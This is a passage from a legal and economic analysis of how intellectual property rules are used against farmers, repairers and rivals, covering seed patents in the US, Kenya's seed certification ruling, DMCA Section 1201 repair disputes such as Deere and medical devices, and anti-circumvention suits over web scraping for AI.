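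Seed prices rose steeply over the same decades. Average prices for corn, soybean and cotton seed, most of which is now genetically modified (GM), were 463% higher in 2020 than in 1990, while the prices farmers received for crops rose by 56%. A farmer therefore had to sell roughly 3.6 times as much produce to buy the same quantity of that seed. Fuglie and MacDonald give the average rise for all seed as 170% in one place and 270% in another, both far above the rise in crop prices.

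In 2018–20, Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for 72% of American corn acres and 66% of soybean acres. USDA also estimated that the four largest owners held 95% of the intellectual property for corn and 84% for soybeans.

Losing the right to save seed can't fully explain why farmers pay more. That explanation fits soybeans best, because they breed true and farmers could otherwise replant them. Farmers had to buy new hybrid corn seed every year long before these rulings, yet corn is among the most concentrated seed markets. In wheat, companies have had access to both certificates and patents, but public varieties and farm-saved seed are still common.

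Genetic engineering was also producing traits worth paying for at the same time, and firms that owned promising traits bought seed companies to bring those traits to market. More mergers after 2015 reduced six global seed and chemical firms to four. Those mergers can't explain the earlier price rise, since seed prices for the mainly GM crops peaked in 2012 at 600% above their 1990 level and were lower by 2020.

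Contract terms may have mattered too. The U.S. Department of Justice's May 2026 statement, *Antitrust Division Secures Seed Tying and Loyalty Program Commitments from Bayer*, describes a Bayer programme that gave independent seed companies discounts only if they met sales targets for both corn and soybeans. Some of its other incentives could discourage those companies from licensing rivals' technology. Bayer dropped these terms and promised not to bring them back for seven years.

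None of these causes is fully separate from patents. Firms bought seed companies partly to sell patented traits through them, and a loyalty discount is more effective when the seller controls technology that buyers need. Fuglie and MacDonald therefore treat stronger rights, biotechnology and consolidation as parts of one process, and don't estimate how much of the price rise each one caused.

They also credit stronger rights with more research. The seven largest seed companies spent less than $2 billion on crop improvement in 1990 and more than $7 billion by 2014. New corn hybrids reached the market faster, yields rose, and crops that resist insects needed less insecticide. This is good evidence that farmers got something for the higher prices. The growth in patents is weaker evidence of innovation, because the courts had made more things patentable.

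So it remains uncertain whether American farmers are worse off overall. They are clearly worse off in one respect: those who want the leading soybean varieties can't replant them, whatever the 1970 Act allows. Some early patents on GM traits have already expired. But the company that developed a trait usually pays to maintain its regulatory approvals in each country, and growers can't sell the crop where an approval has lapsed. Fuglie and MacDonald think it unclear whether generic versions will reach the market.

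Breeders lost an exemption as well. USDA's *More and Better Choices for Farmers* (2023), a report based on public comments and hearings, records complaints about licences that override the research and breeding exemptions in other types of intellectual property right. Small and mid-sized breeders said that the threat of a lawsuit could make them abandon a line of work even if they expected to win. Such disputes leave no court record, as Galanter suggested of successful repeat players. The report recommended that officials consider adding a research or breeder's exemption to patent law.

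### The Justice Department's filing on seed patents

In May 2026 the US Justice Department filed a statement in Corteva's lawsuit against Inari, a newer company that improves seeds by editing their genes. The case concerns how much a competitor may learn from a patented seed. ip fray's *DOJ-ATR filed statement in seed patent case without antitrust claim* (2026) reports that Corteva first sued over one patent, then added four more and hundreds of plant variety certificates. Corteva alleges that Inari obtained its protected seeds, took them abroad and edited them for commercial use.

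Inventors get a patent in exchange for disclosing how their invention works. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) applies that bargain to living things.

1. A written description may not be enough to let anyone else reproduce a plant, so applicants often deposit seed in a public collection. Corteva did this.
2. Patent regulations require applicants to lift all restrictions on public access to such a deposit once the patent is granted.
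3. A competitor can't read a seed as it would a document. It has to order a sample and sequence the genes.
4. Ordering and sequencing a deposit to understand the invention is therefore authorised and cannot be infringement. Nor should a patent owner be able to forbid it through the collection's contract terms.

The Department took no position on whether Inari had infringed. It accepted that other uses of deposited seed, such as growing it commercially in the United States, may be unlawful, and it did not address what else a competitor may do with a deposit. The argument would help rival breeders find out what a patent covers, but it would not let farmers replant patented soybeans or breeders cross them.

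The filing was narrower than some accounts suggest. Dawson, Hubbard and Jenney, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote in June 2026 that the Department had said seed patents were obstructing competition and research. Dawson and Jenney had also led work on the 2023 USDA report. The Department described the industry as highly concentrated and warned that firms could misuse patents against new competitors, but it also said strong patent rights help small innovative companies. Corteva responded in a statement to The Capitol Forum's *Corteva* that it spends about $1 billion a year on seed innovation and licenses the results to start-ups and independent seed companies.

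### Kenya's certification law

Kenya's 1972 Seeds and Plant Varieties Act gives breeders exclusive rights, as the Indian and American statutes do. It also regulates quality by having officials test and certify seed and by allowing only registered merchants to sell it.

The quality rules are meant to protect farmers. A buyer can't tell by looking whether a bag of seed will germinate or carries disease, and finds out only after losing part of a season. Fifteen smallholders challenged the law in 2022. The Standard's *State to appeal verdict on controversial law criminalising seeds sharing* reports that the Attorney General and the Kenya Plant Health Inspectorate Service (KEPHIS) argued that the Act protected small farmers, as consumers, from harmful seed and from the pests, weeds and diseases that uncertified seed can spread.

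The same rules could make those farmers criminals. *Landmark Victory for Kenya's Small-Scale Farmers*, by CIPIT, an intellectual property research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, traces the heaviest penalties to amendments made in 2012. People risked a fine of up to one million shillings (about $7,700) or two years in prison for processing or packaging seed for sale without registering as a merchant, or for offering seed that did not meet certification standards. These offences concern selling, but the farmers argued that the law as a whole also criminalised sharing and exchange. Some of them ran community seed banks, where growers pool traditional varieties and pass them on. Informal networks like these supply most of Kenya's seed.

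The fixed compliance costs were 75,000 shillings for registration and 10,000 shillings a year for renewal. A seed bank that sells 100,000 shillings' worth of seed a year would spend three quarters of its first year's revenue on registration, while a company that sells 100 million shillings' worth would spend less than 0.1 per cent.

### The judgment of 27 November 2025

Justice Rhoda Rutto of the High Court in Machakos ruled for the farmers and declared parts of six sections of the Act, along with several regulations, unconstitutional. The judgment rests on several grounds, which CIPIT sets out:

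- Kenya's constitution requires the state to recognise indigenous technologies and protect the ownership of indigenous seeds. Saving and sharing seed are technologies of this kind, but a system that admits only registered and certified varieties ignores them.
- Criminal penalties for the informal seed system violate the right to food, because they make farmers depend on commercial breeders.
- Inspectors could act on a "reasonable belief" that the law did not define and that farmers had no proper procedure to challenge. This violated the rights to privacy and fair administrative action.
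- The registration fees indirectly discriminated against small farmers. The judge noted that nobody had explained how officials arrived at 75,000 shillings, given what such farmers earn.

The judge also struck down provisions that gave breeders exclusive control over producing, reproducing and marketing protected varieties, though many summaries mention only indigenous seed. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reports that the judge also voided limits on saving seed without notifying the breeder.

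The decision on fees and penalties has a sound basis, because certification helps most when a farmer buys from a distant company. It does much less for someone who takes beans from a neighbour after watching them grow all season, and a possible two-year prison sentence is out of proportion to that risk. KEPHIS still has a reasonable concern about what replaces the rules, since farmers would bear the loss if they bought fake or mislabelled seed. According to Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute* (2026), KEPHIS warned that the law doesn't clearly define indigenous seed, so dealers could pass off uncertified seed as traditional, and that it would become harder to act against factories making fake seed.

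The ruling on breeders' rights may also stop breeders from suing rival companies, because it removes the exclusive right itself instead of only exempting farmers from it. Kenya has been bound by the 1991 UPOV convention since 2016, as the legal scholar Tom Kabau notes in Afronomicslaw. That treaty requires members to give breeders exclusive rights, so if the judgment stands, Parliament will have to write a breeder's right that satisfies both the treaty and the constitution.

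Kenya's certification rules fit the definition of a reversed law better than the American Act does, because they were supposed to protect farmers. The farmers' supporters say the system favours large seed companies, which is plausible, since the fees and penalties burden those companies' informal competitors. But to call it capture, they would need evidence that the companies pushed for the fees or penalties. A regulator that copied rules designed for commercial seed and applied them to everybody could have done the same damage.

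The Kenyan farmers also had a better route to court than PepsiCo's growers in Gujarat. The fifteen of them challenged the provisions directly and together, with support from Greenpeace and the Law Society of Kenya. A win in such a challenge covers every farmer in the same position, whereas Indian farmers have to prove their exemption again in each suit.

The Attorney General and KEPHIS have appealed against the whole judgment. Witness Radio's *The Kenyan government insists on maintaining provisions of the Seed Act* reports their argument that the judge misinterpreted key provisions. The Court of Appeal could therefore overturn both parts of the ruling or treat them differently, for instance by restoring breeders' rights while leaving farmers free to exchange traditional seed.

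## How did a law against digital piracy come to restrict repair?

Congress passed Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 to stop people from pirating films, music and books, but it also restricts repair because it generally forbids getting past software locks. Owners may fix their own tractors or MRI scanners, but many repairs need access to software that the manufacturer has locked. Their right is limited much like American farmers' statutory right to replant seed, which patents have made useless for the leading soybean varieties. Courts have since blocked some attempts to use Section 1201 against makers of compatible parts, and officials have made exceptions for repair. But it is still generally illegal to sell the tools that owners would need to get past the locks.

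### What Congress banned

In 1996 members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, agreed two treaties on copyright in the digital age. The treaties oblige countries to provide remedies against people who break the technical locks that authors, performers and record producers use to protect their rights. They cover only locks that stop acts which neither the rightsholder nor the law allows, so a country could arguably comply by banning only lock-breaking that is done to infringe copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and critic of the resulting US law, points out in *Unintended Consequences*, its catalogue of disputes, that Congress went well beyond what the treaties required.

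Congress meant the ban mainly to benefit copyright owners, but it also set up a process for granting exemptions every three years. This process was a "fail-safe" so that the ban would not stop people from using works lawfully, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Commerce Committee in Congress had warned of a "pay-per-use society", according to NTIA (2024), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions.

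The text of the statute, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, contains three main bans:

- People may not circumvent an access control, which is a technical measure, such as encryption or a password check, that limits who can reach a copyrighted work. Circumvention means getting past it without the copyright owner's permission.
- They may not make, import or supply tools or services for circumventing access controls.
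- They may not make, import or supply tools or services for getting past locks that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as software that prevents copying.

The last two bans apply if the tool is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its seller for circumvention. Congress didn't ban the act of bypassing a copy control, because ordinary copyright law already covers any copying that follows.

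Anyone injured by a violation may sue, not just the copyright owner. A court can impound devices, order the violator to stop, and award either the plaintiff's actual losses and the violator's profits or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, device or service. A farmer who unlocks a tractor once risks up to $2,500 in statutory damages, and a small firm that sells 400 unlocking devices risks between $80,000 and $1 million. A court can triple the award for another violation within three years of a judgment. Anyone who breaks the rules wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain also commits a crime. The maximum for a first offence is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, and both double for later offences.

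### How a lock on a tractor becomes a copyright matter

None of this mentions machinery. Section 1201 reaches a tractor through its software, as follows.

1. American law treats computer programs as copyrighted works, so the code that controls a tractor's engine has copyright protection, as a novel does.
2. The manufacturer usually owns that copyright and keeps it when it sells the tractor.
3. The manufacturer adds a password or some other electronic check, so that the code responds fully only to approved tools. If nobody can reach the code without information that the manufacturer supplies, the check counts as an access control.
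4. A mechanic replaces a broken sensor, but the tractor ignores the new one until someone registers it in the software.
5. The mechanic gets past the check to register the sensor. On a literal reading this is circumvention, even if the mechanic never copies the code and has no interest in doing so.

Congress did consider repair in 1998. Another part of the DMCA lets a machine's owner, or a repairer the owner authorises, make the temporary copy of software that switching on the machine creates. This protects repairers from being sued for copying, but it doesn't cover the separate claim for breaking a lock.

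### Printers, garage doors and a computer game

Manufacturers of everyday goods soon tried to use the new claim against competitors. *Lexmark v. Static Control* concerned toner cartridges, some of which Lexmark sold at a discount to customers who agreed to return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip on each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which rejected any cartridge that failed the check. Static Control sold chips that imitated this exchange so that other firms could refill the cartridges.

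Lexmark won a court order against the chips in 2003, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it in 2004. Lexmark had argued that the exchange controlled access to the program that ran the printer. But anyone who bought the printer could read that program directly from its memory, because Lexmark hadn't encrypted it. The judges compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. By that reasoning, a manufacturer could win the next case by encrypting its code. One of the three judges, Gilbert Merritt, saw this danger and would have required Lexmark to show that the circumvention was meant for piracy.

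*Chamberlain v. Skylink*, from the same year, offered a broader limit on the law. Chamberlain made garage door openers that checked for a constantly changing code, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that could operate them. Chamberlain sued under the ban on tools. The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, ruled for Skylink because Chamberlain had not shown an infringement nexus, meaning a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Homeowners don't infringe copyright by opening their own garage doors. Without this requirement, the court reasoned, any manufacturer could add a little copyrighted text and trivial encryption to its product and then control which other products its customers used with it.

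In 2005 the same court applied this test to repair. Storage Technology, which made automated tape libraries for storing data, had sued an independent repair company for bypassing a password to read the machines' fault messages. The court found that Storage Technology was unlikely to win, partly because the 1998 repair provision made the copying lawful.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement that circumvention be connected to copyright infringement. MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's maker, forbade such programs and used software called Warden to detect them and block players who ran them. The judges held that these players broke their contracts with Blizzard but did not infringe its copyright. Under *Chamberlain*, that would have defeated Blizzard's circumvention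 claim too, but the Ninth Circuit held that MDY had broken the ban on access tools because Glider got past Warden.

The judges relied on a difference in the statute's wording. The ban on tools that bypass copy controls refers to locks that protect "a right of a copyright owner", while the ban on tools that bypass access controls refers only to locks on "a work protected under this title". They concluded that Congress had created a separate right to control access, which an owner could enforce even if no one had infringed the copyright. They did not decide what would happen if an owner used this right in a way that broke competition law.

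*MDY* is closer to the statute's wording, and *Chamberlain* to its purpose. The Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement, which also matters for lawsuits over scraping public websites. Suppose a firm sells a device that gets past a tractor's encrypted login so that farmers can read fault codes and register new parts. *Lexmark* would not help the firm, because the tractor's code is encrypted. A court that followed *Chamberlain* should allow the device, since reading a fault code infringes no copyright. A court bound by *MDY*, which applies in California and eight other western states, would probably have to ban it. If the firm sold nationally, it would have to plan for the stricter reading.

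Many disputes end before a court rules. EFF reports that Texas Instruments threatened three bloggers in 2009 for writing about a hobbyist's work on running other operating systems on the company's calculators. The bloggers took their posts down, then restored them after EFF's lawyers replied for them. EFF's catalogue can't show how common such threats are, because it includes only cases that critics heard about.

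### Permission to break the lock, but not to sell the tool

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular kinds of work from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian acts on a recommendation from the head of the Copyright Office, who must find that the ban will more likely than not hamper lawful uses over the next three years. Supporters of an exemption have to supply the evidence. The Copyright Office now uses a shorter procedure for renewals that nobody meaningfully opposes, but someone still has to petition for them. In the round that ended in 2024, nobody petitioned to renew an exemption that let physically disabled people use alternative controls to play video games, so it was the only existing exemption the Office did not recommend renewing.

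Four of the current exemptions concern repair.

| Product | What owners and repairers may do | First granted | Copyright Office's plan for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, boats and farm machinery | Diagnose, repair and modify functions | 2015 (boats in 2021) | Renew |
| Devices designed mainly for consumers | Diagnose, maintain and repair | 2021 (a narrower version in 2018) | Renew |
| Medical devices | Diagnose, maintain and repair | 2021 | Full review |
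| Commercial food equipment in shops and restaurants | Diagnose, maintain and repair | 2024 | Renew |

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered an exemption for commercial and industrial equipment in general, but the Librarian of Congress granted one only for equipment such as soft-serve ice cream machines.

The Librarian's exemptions can lift only the ban on the act of circumvention. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), people sued for supplying a circumvention tool cannot use an exemption as a defence. A farmer may therefore break the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a programmer who sells the farmer the software to do so may still be liable. Most farmers can't write such software themselves, so they can't easily use the exemption.

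The law still leaves some room for circumvention services and tools. Independent repair companies also rely on the exemptions when they work for customers. The statute bans circumvention services as well as devices, but only those that meet one of the three tests, and a repair company can argue that its service is mainly repair. Section 1201 also contains several permanent exceptions. One covers people who need to analyse a program so that another program can work with it, and expressly allows them to develop tools and, in some circumstances, share them. The exceptions for encryption research and security testing also allow some tools. Congress evidently knew how to permit a tool for a lawful purpose, but it gave the Librarian no power to do so. Only Congress can change that, and some members have proposed doing so.

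### The dispute over hospital equipment

Medical device makers have fought the exemption for repairing their devices since it began. Two of their trade associations sued the Library of Congress in 2022, and the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them on 1 September 2026. *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026), available from LAW.co, upheld the Librarian's view that repair is likely to be fair use, which copyright law allows without the owner's permission. The software is functional, a repairer uses it to fix a broken machine, and nobody sells copies of it. The court was reviewing whether the Librarian had acted reasonably, so it did not hold that every such repair is lawful.

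The associations had also argued that the software's main purpose was repair and maintenance, so repairers were not using it for a new purpose. The judges noted that the associations had pointed to no evidence for this in the record. Comments on renewing the exemption were due on 28 September, less than four weeks later. According to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, AdvaMed, one of the two associations, submitted sworn declarations from device executives. AdvaMed argued that servicing software is a different work from the software that runs a scan, and that manufacturers lock and sell it separately. Philips and groups representing the film, music and video game industries also opposed renewal.

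That was enough to send the exemption back for a full review. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) says the Office intends to recommend renewing every other existing exemption. Supporters of medical repair have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Replies are due on 22 March. New and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

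AdvaMed's new argument should be taken seriously. If a manufacturer really sells its servicing software as a separate product, a repairer who breaks the lock to use it without paying may be taking a sale from the manufacturer, which counts against fair use. But hospitals also complain about the practical effects of the locks, and Trimedx, an independent repair company, told the Office that locks had left it to choose between the manufacturer's expensive servicing and an unusable device. A manufacturer that controls the only way to service its machines can charge more than the software is worth.

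The episode also shows the advantage of repeat players. The manufacturers lost in court for lack of evidence, supplied it in the next round, and could try again in 2030. Their opponents have to defend the same permission every three years, although some are established repair companies that can also hire lawyers.

### John Deere's tractors

Deere & Company, the largest American maker of farm machinery, opposed the vehicle exemption when the Copyright Office first considered it in 2015. It argued that people who buy a tractor don't own its software and have only an implied licence, for the life of the tractor, to use the software to operate it. Deere also warned that unlocking the software would endanger safety and let competitors copy its code.

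The Librarian granted the exemption anyway, but delayed it by a year so that safety and environmental regulators could prepare. At first, only owners could unlock their vehicles' software. The 2018 version dropped that condition, which helped farmers who wanted to pay a mechanic.

Even so, many farmers could not do the repairs because they didn't have the software. According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in January 2025 that Deere gave the full version of its diagnostic program, Service ADVISOR, only to authorised dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics could get a weaker version, which couldn't reprogram the tractor's electronic controllers or search Deere's troubleshooting database. A farmer whose combine stopped during harvest might have to wait for a dealer. In its complaint, the FTC cited internal documents in which Deere treated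 the restrictions as a way to sell more parts.

The FTC sued under competition law, not copyright law, and five states joined it: Arizona, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Deere argued that it could not monopolise the repair market because its dealers, not Deere itself, did the repairs. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston let the case proceed, reasoning that Deere decided who could have the program and so could keep competitors out. He also accepted that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not have been able to estimate how much the restrictions would cost them over the tractor's life.

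Deere then settled two cases. In a class action by farmers, it agreed to pay $99 million and make its digital repair tools widely available. Johnston gave that settlement preliminary approval on 18 May 2026. On 8 July Deere settled with the FTC and the five states. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Secures Settlement with Deere & Company* (2026) sets out the main terms, which last ten years:

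- Deere must offer farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, including the ability to clear fault codes and pair new electronic parts with a machine.
- It must offer them future tools once more than half of its American dealers have them.
- It must tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

Deere can still charge for all this on "fair and reasonable" terms. According to Paul, Weiss, the factors in that test include what dealers pay, what other manufacturers charge, and whether owners and independent repairers can afford the price. A farmer may therefore have access to a tool but find it too expensive for one repair a year.

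Both settlements leave section 1201 unchanged. A farmer who uses a tool that Deere supplies has the copyright owner's permission and so is not circumventing anything. But a company that wants to sell a rival tool still faces the ban, and so do people who repair other manufacturers' machines. The FTC settlement will also expire in 2036, unless Deere breaks its terms and a court extends it.

It is hard to say how much of the farmers' trouble section 1201 caused. The FTC alleged that only Deere had the knowledge to develop a fully functional repair tool. If so, other firms might have struggled to build one even if the law had allowed it, and repealing the ban on tools would not have been enough. But a firm has little reason to spend years learning how Deere's software works if it could face large damages for selling the result. Secrecy and the legal ban probably reinforced each other. The settlements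 address secrecy by making Deere provide its own tools, which a broader exemption would not have done.

Few people buy a garage door opener for its software, and manufacturers didn't need a new right to encourage them to write it, although they own the copyright in that code and so Congress was formally protecting them too. The narrower charge, that a promised safeguard failed, is better supported, because the fail-safe does little for people who need someone else's tool. There is little sign of capture here, since the pressure for the ban came mainly from companies worried about piracy. Makers of printers and garage door openers found another use for it later.

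### Authors and the platforms that sell their books

The ban can also work against authors, who are among the people it was meant to protect. Suppose a novelist sells audiobooks through a platform that puts its own lock on every file. A listener who has bought 200 titles there can't easily move them to another company's app, and may not want to start again elsewhere. The novelist then has to keep selling on that platform to reach the listener, even if the platform cuts her share of the price. The novelist Cory Doctorow has kept his audiobooks off Audible, Amazon's audiobook shop, because it insisted on such locks.

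An author who keeps the copyright could arguably solve this by giving listeners permission to unlock the book, because Section 1201 defines circumvention as getting past a lock "without the authority of the copyright owner". But there are three obstacles. Many authors have assigned or exclusively licensed the relevant rights to a publisher. Listeners also need a program to remove the lock, and a program that opens one author's files will usually open everyone else's, so its maker can't rely on one author's consent. Finally, anyone injured by a violation may sue, so the platform could try to bring its own claim even if it owns no copyright in the book.

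An early criminal case shows the risk to toolmakers. ElcomSoft, a Russian company, sold a program that converted Adobe e-books into ordinary PDF files and removed the publishers' restrictions. EFF recounts that American authorities arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a programmer who had worked on it, after he spoke at a conference in 2001. He spent several weeks in jail and could not go home for five months. Prosecutors then charged ElcomSoft, and a jury acquitted it in December 2002. The acquittal did not make such programs lawful, because a company can sue for damages without proving wilfulness, which prosecutors must prove.

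Authors can also benefit from these locks. A writer whose new book appears on a pirate site in its first week may lose significant sales, and some writers choose locks when a platform offers the choice. The case against section 1201 is stronger where the platform decides for the author and can then use the law to keep the lock in place. How much money authors lose from this is unknown, and would depend on how many readers would switch platforms if they could take their books with them.

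### What rightsholders and manufacturers say in its defence

Film studios and record companies have good reasons to want a law against breaking digital locks. A streaming service can offer thousands of films for a small monthly fee because subscribers don't keep them. If a subscriber could easily save every film during one month and then cancel, the service would have to charge far more or offer less. Film rentals and library e-book loans also depend on people not keeping copies.

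The law also bans tools for breaking digital locks because few people can break encryption themselves, but one skilled programmer can write a program that millions of people use. The seller can't ensure that buyers use it only lawfully. For example, a tool that unlocks a games console for repair might also let it run pirated games. The Librarian of Congress addressed that concern in 2021 by allowing repairers to bypass console locks only to fix the disc drive, and by requiring them to restore the locks afterwards.

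The argument is much weaker for tractors and garage doors. A pirated film can replace a ticket or a subscription, but a copy of a tractor's engine software is of little use without the tractor. Deere warned that competitors might copy the code for their own machines, but that would already infringe copyright. Requiring a link between breaking a digital lock and infringing copyright would leave the protection for streaming largely intact, since saving a film from a subscription without permission usually infringes copyright. But studios would have to prove more against toolmakers, who would point to whatever lawful uses their programs had.

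Manufacturers' other main argument is that software locks prevent dangerous or polluting changes. A careless change to braking software could kill someone, and some owners disable emissions controls to get more power or avoid repairs. The US Environmental Protection Agency opposed the vehicle exemption in 2015 for that reason. A lock can prevent tampering that inspectors could usually only punish later.

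The Copyright Office has generally declined to weigh such concerns, because its job is to decide copyright questions. Its exemptions don't excuse anyone from other laws, and the Clean Air Act separately bans both tampering with emissions controls and selling devices that defeat them. Section 1201 is also a poor safety rule, since it protects a lock only if there is copyrighted code behind it and lets the manufacturer decide who may get past it. Deere's settlement with the FTC and the states now requires the company to give farmers and independent mechanics the means to restart a machine that has shut itself down because of an emissions fault.

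## Can platforms use the anti-circumvention law to keep rivals away from public data?

Google and the discussion site Reddit have sued under section 1201 over web pages that anyone can read for free. Other people wrote most of what appears on those pages, whereas Deere owned the code behind its locks. By November 2026, Google had lost twice and Reddit had won most of its first round. A publisher that had only posted a request for crawlers to stay away had also lost its claim.

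### Why platforms turned to section 1201

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text. Many AI products also search the web when a user asks a question, so they need current pages too. Reddit is useful for both training and search. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) says that it has a daily audience of more than 100 million people and that Google and OpenAI have signed agreements to use its content. Google's deal is reportedly worth about $60 million a year, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

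Companies without such a deal can scrape the material, or collect pages automatically. Reddit tries to block scrapers on its own site, but Google's search results also show extracts from Reddit posts. Reddit alleges that three scraping companies together collected almost three billion Google result pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. One of them, SerpApi, is a Texas company that sells Google's search results to other businesses. Reddit also sued one of SerpApi's customers, the AI search company Perplexity.

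Platforms have few other good claims. Only a copyright owner or exclusive licensee can sue for infringement, and Reddit's users own their posts, while Google doesn't own the pages it links to. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting data from public web pages probably doesn't break the main federal hacking law. In 2024 a California judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service barred a company from scraping public data, a ruling that SerpApi (2026) cites in its defence. Claims of unfair competition or unjust enrichment often fail too, because federal copyright law overrides them.

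Section 1201 avoids most of these problems, because the plaintiff doesn't have to own the copyright or prove a loss. The claim also concerns how the scraper reached the text, so the plaintiff can largely avoid arguing over whether using the text to build AI is fair use.

### A notice and a lock

Website owners use a robots.txt file to list the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, used these files to instruct OpenAI's crawler not to scrape its sites. It alleges that OpenAI ignored the instructions, and argued that doing so was circumvention. On 15 December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation according to the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025).

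Judge Stein (2025) compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign in *Opinion & Order*. A crawler needs no password or special step to get past the file, so it doesn't control access. OpenAI also didn't disable anything by ignoring it. Ziff Davis's copyright infringement claims continued.

Google's SearchGuard, launched in January 2025, is closer to a lock. It is designed to block queries from automated programs and allow those from people's browsers. Google says the system took tens of thousands of person-hours and millions of dollars to build. Google and Reddit both allege that SerpApi bypassed it, so Reddit is suing over the bypassing of a system that Google built and runs.

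| | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI (New York, December 2025) | Google v. SerpApi (California, July and November 2026) | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity (New York, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue? | Not in dispute, since Ziff Davis owns its articles | Anyone injured, including a company that owns no copyright in the content | Anyone injured whose interests the law arguably protects, including Reddit |
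| Is there an access control? | No | Not where the results contain no copyrighted content | Yes, on the facts alleged |
| Whose permission does the lock need? | Not in dispute | The copyright owners', which Google failed to show | The copyright owners', but general permission is enough |
| What remains open? | Whether a robots.txt file that really blocks visitors would count | Whether Google can show permission for licensed content | Whether Reddit can prove its allegations, and whether it needs an infringement nexus |

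All these rulings came before trial. The judges assumed the plaintiffs' factual allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a violation. No court has yet ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*).

Under the ruling against Ziff Davis, a publisher that relies on a robots.txt file gets no protection from section 1201, while a company that can pay for a serious anti-bot system may get it. This puts smaller publishers at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than Google's spending suggests, because they can buy bot-blocking from a hosting or security company.

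### Where the two SearchGuard rulings differ

SerpApi argued that only people with a copyright interest may sue under the law. Both judges rejected this because the statute refers to "any person injured". In Reddit's case, Judge Paul Engelmayer wrote that the site "epitomizes" the online market in copyrighted works that Congress wanted to promote, according to MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026).

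The first difference is what the lock protects. Google described its results as publicly available information arranged by relevance, often with a "Knowledge Panel", a box that may contain a licensed photograph. Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 20 July that SearchGuard can't be a copyright lock when a page of results has no copyrighted content, and she dismissed that part of the case for good. As PPC Land (2026) describes it, the order depends on what Google said about its own pages, so it is narrower than Novaknown's summary of it as a final decision that ordinary search results are not copyrighted works.

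According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Engelmayer thought at least some of the short extracts from Reddit posts in Google's results were plausibly original enough for copyright, because they ran to several sentences. An ordinary page of results might therefore contain protected text, but the plaintiff would have to allege and prove this.

SerpApi and Perplexity also argued that a measure can't control access to pages that any person can open. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents and stays shut for other visitors. The comparison makes Reddit's case look stronger than it is, because SearchGuard lets any member of the public open the pages and blocks only automated requests for them.

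The second difference, over permission, has decided Google's case so far. Under the statute, an access control must operate "with the authority of the copyright owner". Gonzalez Rogers read *MDY v. Blizzard*, which usually counts against toolmakers, as requiring the copyright owner to install or authorise the control. Google had said only that it held licences to display the images.

Google tried again on 10 August and named four sources of permission. SerpApi answered each of them.

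- An unnamed licensing partner requires Google to protect its content from unauthorised access. SerpApi replied that this could simply mean keeping hackers out of Google's internal servers.
- An unnamed content provider requires that outsiders can't download its material. SerpApi replied that downloading is copying, which is a different matter from access.
- Reddit's agreement tells Google not to help others extract and sell its content, and Reddit had asked Google for technical protection. SerpApi replied that Reddit doesn't own its users' posts.
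- Google's privacy policy promises to protect users' information. SerpApi replied that a notice from Google isn't permission from a copyright owner.

SerpApi also complained that Google had not shown the court any of the three contracts. The only images Google identified were of the baseball players Babe Ruth and Willie Mays, and SerpApi said the Ruth image, from 1921, was out of copyright. On 9 November Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four sources, though she accepted that permission does not require a written contract.

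Engelmayer had required less in his ruling of 31 July. He held that copyright holders need only have authorised measures to control access in general, and that Reddit's user agreement and its contract with Google plausibly did so. He distinguished the first Google ruling because Google had merely asserted that it had licences, whereas Reddit had described specific restrictions. The two courts' rulings have been harder to reconcile since November, when Google lost despite also relying on its agreement with Reddit. The pleadings may explain some of the difference, since Google had repeated Reddit's description of the agreement instead of quoting the text.

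Platforms may be able to fix this problem by changing their contracts. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, a post on the law blog internetcases, suggests that companies will have stronger claims if their contracts clearly document who may deploy protective technology. A platform could add a sentence to its user terms authorising itself and its partners to block automated access. Few users would read it, and none could negotiate it. Because the repeat player writes the standard contract, the owner's permission could become a formality. People who left the site before the change would not have agreed to it, so their old posts might remain outside the platform's claim.

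### What is still undecided

Google had until 30 November to file a third version of its complaint, or the court would dismiss the case permanently. Whether Google met that deadline is unconfirmed.

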